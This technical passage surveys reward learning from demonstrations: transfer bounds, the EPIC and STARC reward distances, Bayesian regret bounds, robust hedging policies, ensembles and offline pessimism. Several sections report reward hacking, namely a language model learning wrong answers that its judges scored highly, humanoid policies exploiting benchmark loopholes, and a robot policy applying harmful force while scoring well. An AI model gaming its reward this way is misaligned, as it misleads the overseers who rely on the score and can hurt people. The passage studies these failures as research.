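Retraining can work in practice without a proof that the reward is free of the old dynamics. Sapora and colleagues changed Hopper, Walker and Ant by either replacing 5% of the robot's actions with random ones or altering its limb lengths and joint ranges. New policies trained on their improved rewards beat cloned policies in both tests, and the shaping term helped further. Their classifiers took only states as input, so the rewards couldn't penalise an action directly, the way the button penalty does.

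### From value errors to regret

Another way to resolve the ambiguity is to set part of the reward in advance. In their sepsis simulator, Hao and colleagues assume that the reward for giving no treatment is known in every state. If the expert follows the maximum causal entropy model, only one reward then fits its behaviour. The learner can use this reward with new dynamics, but the results depend on the assumed no-treatment reward being right.

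Their theorem bounds the regret of the new policy by a constant times the error in its action values:

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{B\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|\,\kappa}}{(1-\gamma)\,\tau\,\sqrt{\epsilon}}\;\|\hat q - q^*\|$$

Here $q^*(s,a)$ is the correct value of an action in the new environment, $\hat q$ is the estimate based on the transferred reward, and the norm is the root-mean-square error over data from the new environment. Regret here includes a penalty, with weight $\tau$, for deviating from a reference policy. $B$ is an upper limit on the size of the action values, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions.

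The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective length of the task, and $\kappa$ is the best policy's coverage factor, which is large when that policy's behavior is rare in the data. The weight $\tau$ is also called the temperature. When the reference policy is uniform, the new policy chooses actions in proportion to $\exp(\hat q/\tau)$, so at a low temperature a small error in the values can change which action it favors. The smallest probability that the best policy gives to any action is $\epsilon$, which the proof uses to convert errors in values into errors in action probabilities.

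Lowering the temperature weakens the bound both directly and by reducing $\epsilon$. Suppose two actions have values that differ by 1. At $\tau = 0.4$, the best policy takes the worse action 7.6% of the time, and the factor $1/(\tau\sqrt\epsilon)$ is about 9. At $\tau = 0.05$, it takes the worse action about twice in a billion choices, and the factor is about 440,000. The bound is therefore of little use for policies that nearly always choose the best action.

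The bound on regret also shrinks slowly with more data, as $n^{-1/4}$, because the bound on the squared error in $\hat q$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Halving the regret bound takes 16 times as much data from both environments.

In the simulator, regret was much less sensitive to value errors than the constant allows. The earlier results used a temperature of 0.05, but Hao and colleagues found the same pattern at 0.2 and 0.4. At those temperatures, estimating the reward and the new action values jointly reduced the squared value error by 75% and 63%, respectively, but reduced regret by only 4.2% and 1.4%. Their altered dynamics kept the same set of possible transitions, which is an easier change than one that makes new states reachable.

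### Pooling many demonstrators

Coverage is hard to guarantee because a new environment can send a policy to states its demonstrator rarely visited. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by combining demonstrations from people with different rewards. When a train line closes, for example, commuters change their routes according to how much they care about speed, cost and crowding, but no commuter has shown what they would do at every station. The method assumes that each person's choices combine the same $k$ patterns with different weights. It can then learn the patterns at each station from the people who use that station, and each commuter's weights from the stations they use.

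Their theorem bounds the regret in the new environment by $R(\pi^*) + R(\hat\pi)$, one term for the best policy and one for the trained policy. With enough data, and up to constants and a logarithmic factor,

$$R(\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{A(\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\,c_0}\,\sqrt{\frac{k\,\nu}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of observed choices and $\nu$ measures how concentrated they are on a few people or states. $A(\pi)$ measures how strongly errors in the estimated choice patterns affect the reward in the states that $\pi$ visits. The pooled coverage $c_0$ replaces the requirement that every person visit every state. It is zero if the people who visit some state are too alike to separate the patterns there. If everyone who uses a station cares only about speed, their choices reveal nothing about how cost matters at that station. This bound halves with four times as much data.

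Tran and colleagues tested the role of coverage by deleting data. In some states they removed the observations most informative about one pattern, and in comparable states they removed the same number without targeting it. The extra error appeared mainly in the targeted pattern, as the theory predicts.

One test of transfer used a simulated recommender system whose users tire of topics. The new environment increasingly withheld each user's favourite genre, which pushed policies into states that the user's own data didn't cover. For every extra 10 percentage points of time spent in such states, the returns of two comparison methods, IQ-Learn and GenPQR, fell by about 17 points. The pooled method's return showed no clear change (an estimated gain of 2.6 points, 95% interval −3.2 to 8.3).

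The test suited the pooled method because the simulated users' preferences had only four hidden dimensions. The experiments also used a faster approximation of the theorem's reward calculation. The theorem assumes that the planner has the new environment's exact dynamics, and the transfer test provided them. If the planner has to learn the dynamics, the policy can exploit errors in them as well as in the reward. For that case, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a planning horizon within which a policy can avoid a relaxed form of exploitation.

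## How can the damage be bounded or reduced when the true reward is unknown?

The researchers who documented these failures could score each finished policy with the true reward, which someone who has only demonstrations can't do. Some methods check a learned reward before anyone trains a policy on it, and others estimate or limit how much true reward a policy loses, but each needs something that may be missing in practice.

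### Comparing two rewards without training a policy

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that, unlike squared error, ignores shaping and scale. It begins by standardising each reward:

$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma r(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are a random state, action and next state, drawn independently. Shaping changes a step's reward and the average rewards in the bracket by amounts that cancel. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of steps. It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

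Suppose a cube is either on the table or on a stack, and at each step the arm can move it or leave it. The true reward is 1 for every step that ends with the cube on the stack, and $\gamma = 0.9$. One learned reward adds potential-based shaping to the true reward, with a potential of 10 when the cube is on the stack. Another gives 1 only when the arm moves the cube onto the stack. The calculation treats all states and actions as equally likely.

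| Step | True | Shaped | Placing | True, standardised | Shaped, standardised | Placing, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table to table | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.275 |
| Table to stack | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| Stack to table | 0 | −10 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.225 |
| Stack to stack | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.225 |

The placing reward averages 0.5 from the table, 0 from the stack and 0.25 overall, so its first standardised entry is $0 + 0.9\times0.5 - 0.5 - 0.9\times0.25 = -0.275$. The shaped reward has a distance of 0 from the true one. The placing reward agrees with the true reward on three of the four steps, but the standardised versions of the two have a correlation of only 0.10 and a distance of 0.67. A policy trained on the placing reward keeps taking the cube down and putting it back, and its true return is 5.3 instead of 10.

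Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy trained to the optimum on $\hat r$ has

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16K\,\|r\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(r,\hat r)$$

where $\|r\|_2$ is the root-mean-square true reward and $K$ is a coverage factor for the best policies under the two rewards. The bound holds under any dynamics, provided that $K$ is large enough for them. It is also very loose. In the example, $K$ is 4 and the bound is about 300, although no policy can lose more than 10. Guaranteeing a regret below 1 would take a distance of about 0.002.

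The distance is more useful for ranking rewards. Gleave and colleagues tested it on a maze in which a ball must get round a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in several ways and trained new policies on each reward. The first column of distances uses steps from a random policy, and the second adds steps from an expert.

| Reward | Distance, random data | Distance, mixed data | New policy's true return |
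|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

The policies trained alongside the two adversarial rewards earned −5.4 and −5.1, so EPIC detected a problem that did not show in their performance. But Gleave and colleagues built the mirage reward to get a misleadingly good EPIC score. It matches the true reward except near a spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random exploration rarely reaches that spot, so on random data EPIC rates the mirage as closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards.

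### A distance with a guarantee in both directions

EPIC's bound also depends on how someone happens to write the true reward. If the shaped version in the example were the true reward, $\|r\|_2$ and the bound would be ten times as large, although nothing about the task would have changed. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, address this with a family of distances tied to one environment. One member standardises the reward using the value function $V^\pi$ of any fixed policy, such as a random one:

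$$c(r)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[r(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

Here $S'$ follows the real dynamics. The method then divides each standardised reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the results. For the cube, a random policy gives the same standardised values as EPIC. In other cases STARC and EPIC can differ, because STARC also ignores shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes. These shifts are harmless only while the dynamics stay the same.

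For any two policies such that $\hat r$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, the STARC distance $d$ gives

$$G_r(\pi_1) - G_r(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi G_r(\pi) - \min_\pi G_r(\pi)\big)\,d(r,\hat r)$$

where $U$ is a constant for the environment. There is also a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant, which some such pair of policies always reaches. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. EPIC has no such lower bound.

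On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, this version of STARC had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. Estimates are less reliable in continuous environments. On a simulated reaching task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the correct distance is 0 and the maximum is 2. The estimates still ranked the test rewards correctly.

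### Who supplies the reference?

Both distances need a reference reward, ideally the true one. Someone who had the true reward could train on it directly, so these distances are mostly useful for testing reward learners on benchmarks. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for datasets that contain true rewards.

Gleave and colleagues suggest learning a good stand-in for the true reward once, from a large human dataset. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, then its distance from any other reward differs from the true reward's distance by at most 0.05. But confirming that the stand-in is this close requires some access to the true reward. They also suggest comparing rewards from different learners and trusting the largest group that agrees. This fails when the learners share a mistake, as they might if they all trained on recordings in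 which a spoon approaches the mouth from the front.

*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) used EPIC distance to compare learned rewards with hand-written reference rewards on four simulated arm tasks. The paper's own method had the lowest distances, 0.47 to 0.54, but a distance of 0.49 means a correlation of only about 0.52. ORIL's distances were all about 0.70, so its rewards had almost no correlation with the references.

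A hand-written reference reward can also be wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) trained 67 policies to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl. Nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Scripted policies scored about as well by hopping while facing backwards or by rocking in place. A learned reward that closely matched the benchmark's would have the same loopholes.

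Missing data is another problem, because EPIC averages over steps that may never occur. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a 10-by-10 grid. It has at least 10,000 conceivable steps between cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can take fewer than 400 of them. They propose a distance that handles such gaps better but still compares one reward with another.

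### Bounding the loss over many plausible rewards

A learner that doesn't know the true reward can keep every reward that fits the demonstrations reasonably well. Bayesian IRL computes a posterior distribution over rewards, in which each reward's probability depends on how likely it makes the demonstrations, usually under a Boltzmann-rational model of the expert.

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the posterior to estimate how much a given policy might lose. They draw $N$ rewards from it, all scaled to the same size. For each reward they find the best policy and calculate the regret of the policy under test. They then sort the regrets and pick one near the top of the list, at position

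$$k = \Big\lceil N\alpha + z\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac12 \Big\rceil$$

With 1,000 rewards sampled from the posterior, $\alpha = 0.95$ and $z = 1.645$, the bound is the 961st smallest regret. With about 95% confidence, the policy's regret is no higher than this under at least 95% of the posterior. The 950th smallest regret would be the plain estimate of the 95th percentile, and the extra 11 places allow for sampling error. The formula assumes independent samples, but the usual sampling method produces correlated ones, so the true confidence may be lower.

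On 200 random grids, the bound averaged 0.94 after a single demonstration and was correct in about 98% of cases. An earlier bound based on Syed and Schapire's theory was 143, even though the largest possible regret on these grids is 10. It would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. In a driving simulator, one demonstration was enough to rank a careful driver above a careless one, and both above a policy that tried to hit other cars. A bound based only on how often each feature occurred ranked the careful driver last.

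The bound failed when the learner's model assumed the demonstrator was much more rational than it was. In one test, the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time. When Brown and Niekum set the model's rationality parameter to 50, the bound was often lower than the true regret. Values above 1 and up to 10 worked well, but Brown and Niekum leave open how to choose the value.

### A policy that hedges

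The posterior can also guide training. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, choose the policy that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[G_R(\pi)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[G_R(\pi)\big]$$

where $R$ is a reward drawn from the posterior. The conditional value at risk, CVaR, is the policy's average return under the worst $1-\alpha$ share of rewards. With $\lambda = 1$ the policy is optimal for the mean reward, and smaller values make it more cautious.

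Suppose a green cube stands between a robot arm and the stack. The arm can reach straight for the stack and knock the cube to the floor, or go slowly around it. Three reward functions explain the demonstrations equally well but differ in how much they reward speed and penalise a fallen cube.

| Policy | Speed matters most | Both matter a little | Fallen cube matters most | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
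| Straight through | 90 | 80 | 0 | 56.7 | 0 |
| Around | 30 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Straight in a quarter of runs | 45 | 65 | 45 | 51.7 | 45 |

The policy that is optimal for the mean reward always goes straight through. With $\alpha = 2/3$, CVaR is the return under the worst of the three rewards, and the mixture is the best choice for any $\lambda$ below 0.9. It lowers the mean return by 5 points but raises the worst-case return from 0 to 45, which is higher than under either pure policy.

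The hedge still knocks the green cube down in a quarter of runs, because it protects the average return under each reward rather than the outcome of each run. The result also depends on the objective, since minimising the largest regret instead would send the arm straight through in half the runs. Brown and colleagues also offer a version that measures each policy's return relative to the demonstrator's.

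The paper that introduced this hedging method gives the example of a factory that must decide whether to replace ageing machine parts. Doing nothing is cheapest on average but risks a very large cost. The hedging policy sometimes replaced parts, which cost little on average and made the worst outcomes much milder. The original method needs known dynamics and a finite set of states. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends it to continuous tasks with unknown dynamics.

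### When the true reward is not among the candidates

Now suppose the green cube is fragile and expensive, and the true reward gives −500 for going straight through and 60 for going around. None of the three candidates is close to this reward. The mixture earns −80, a regret of 140, although its largest regret under any candidate was 45.

If the true reward is within $\varepsilon$ of some candidate at every state and action, a policy's regret can exceed its regret under that candidate by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The posterior guarantees nothing beyond this. More demonstrations can make matters worse. With the short-sighted operator described earlier, they would narrow the posterior around the wrong value for the stack, and the bound computed from it would tighten without becoming correct. Brown and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee safety.

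### Taking the lowest of several rewards

Other remedies change the training. One is to use the lowest prediction of several reward models as the reward. This reduces the learner-side error in the regret decomposition, which is the overvaluing of what the trained policy does, because the minimum can't exceed any one model's prediction. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that the minimum prevents exploitation as long as at least one model does not overestimate, whereas one model's overestimate can still inflate the average.

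The minimum also undervalues good behaviour, which increases the expert-side error. If five models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, their minimum is on average 0.12 too low. Lowering every reward by the same amount is harmless in a task of fixed length, but the models usually disagree more in unfamiliar states, so the policy avoids those states even when they are good.

Most recent tests use language models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used a larger reward model in place of the true reward. When a policy was trained on a single learned reward, its score from the larger model rose and then fell. An ensemble of three reward models did better, as did a single network with three outputs, which needs much less compute. However, *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human preferences and found several real exploits that ensembles did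 not prevent. Models fine-tuned from the same network can share its errors, much as Xu and Denil's ensemble failed on unfamiliar images.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same limit with a group of language models judging answers to school mathematics problems. Combining their judgements made the reward smoother, but late in training the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The trained model had apparently learned to give wrong answers that all the judges rated highly.

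### Staying close to the expert or the data

Penalizing the policy for departing from the expert's behaviour limits both errors together. Relative to the expert, they add up to at most $\varepsilon$ times the total difference between the two occupancy measures. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\gamma = 0.99$, and the penalty keeps that difference to 0.1 after scaling both measures to probability distributions. The errors then add up to at most 0.5 points, compared with 10 without the penalty. But if true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty also prevents the policy from beating the expert by more than 5 points, however good the learned reward is.

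Offline algorithms penalise departures from the data, which helps only if the data rule out bad behaviour. In *Mind the Gap*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained three such algorithms on 12 D4RL datasets after reversing the sign of half or all of the rewards. RGM is their own method. The scores are averages on a scale where an expert gets about 100.

| Method | True rewards | Half reversed | All reversed |
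|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 58.2 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| IQL | 59.8 | 32.0 | 14.0 |
| CQL | 60.5 | 35.5 | −0.3 |
| RGM | 54.1 | 52.0 | 41.9 |

Behaviour cloning scored 39.5, so all three standard algorithms did worse than cloning once half the rewards were wrong. On hopper-medium with every reward reversed, CQL scored 11.2, far below ATAC's 91.5 in the survival-instinct experiments. Those experiments deleted falls and tuned the pessimism, which may explain much of the gap. A penalty at its usual setting does not protect against a reversed reward.

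### New labels where the policy goes

Labelling the trained policy's behaviour reduces the learner-side error. In the two-loop example, a few such labels would have revealed which loop was overrated. The next policy may exploit another error in the learned reward, which is why the Atari agents needed labels throughout training.

Other methods use uncertainty to choose what to ask people. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses Brown and Niekum's bound to decide where to ask for another demonstration. Shin and colleagues ask people to compare stored clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees, which worked better than the alternatives they tried. Their method needs no new interaction with the environment, but it can't reveal errors in how the learned reward scores behaviour that nobody has recorded.

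New labels help only if the labeller can see what went wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested methods in which a language model writes a reward as code, a policy trains on it, and the model revises the code after feedback on the policy. Further rounds brought diminishing returns. Two of the paper's authors also watched videos of the policies and rated whether they had completed the task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on simple arm tasks, but at only 0.36 on tasks that involved assisting a patient and 0.26 on humanoid tasks. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Contact force is hard to judge from a video, and in a real home this kind of labelling would start only after the robot had hurt someone.

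### Correcting a reward with one demonstration

RGM (reward gap minimisation) repairs a given reward without further interaction with the environment. It adds a learned correction to the reward, trains a pessimistic policy on the sum, and adjusts the correction until that policy's occupancy measure resembles the expert's. It compares the two with a classifier that separates expert data from the rest. The final policy clones recorded actions, with weights based on the corrected reward. The correction mainly reduces the expert-side error by raising rewards that are too low for the expert's actions, while the pessimism limits the learner-side error outside the data.

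Each of the 12 tests used a single expert run. RGM scored almost as well with half the rewards reversed as with the true rewards. If those reversals were random, the rewards carried no information on average, so most of the improvement must have come from the expert run and the data. In a small grid, though, RGM did use a partly correct reward, keeping the penalties for dangerous cells and removing a false penalty on the expert's path.

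RGM does worse than both IQL and CQL when trained on the true rewards. It also can't make up for poor data, and scored 0.2 on halfcheetah-random with every version of the reward. With all rewards reversed, it beat cloning on only 7 of the 12 datasets. On walker2d-medium, the reversal cut its score from 73.3 to 38.4, while cloning scored 75.3.
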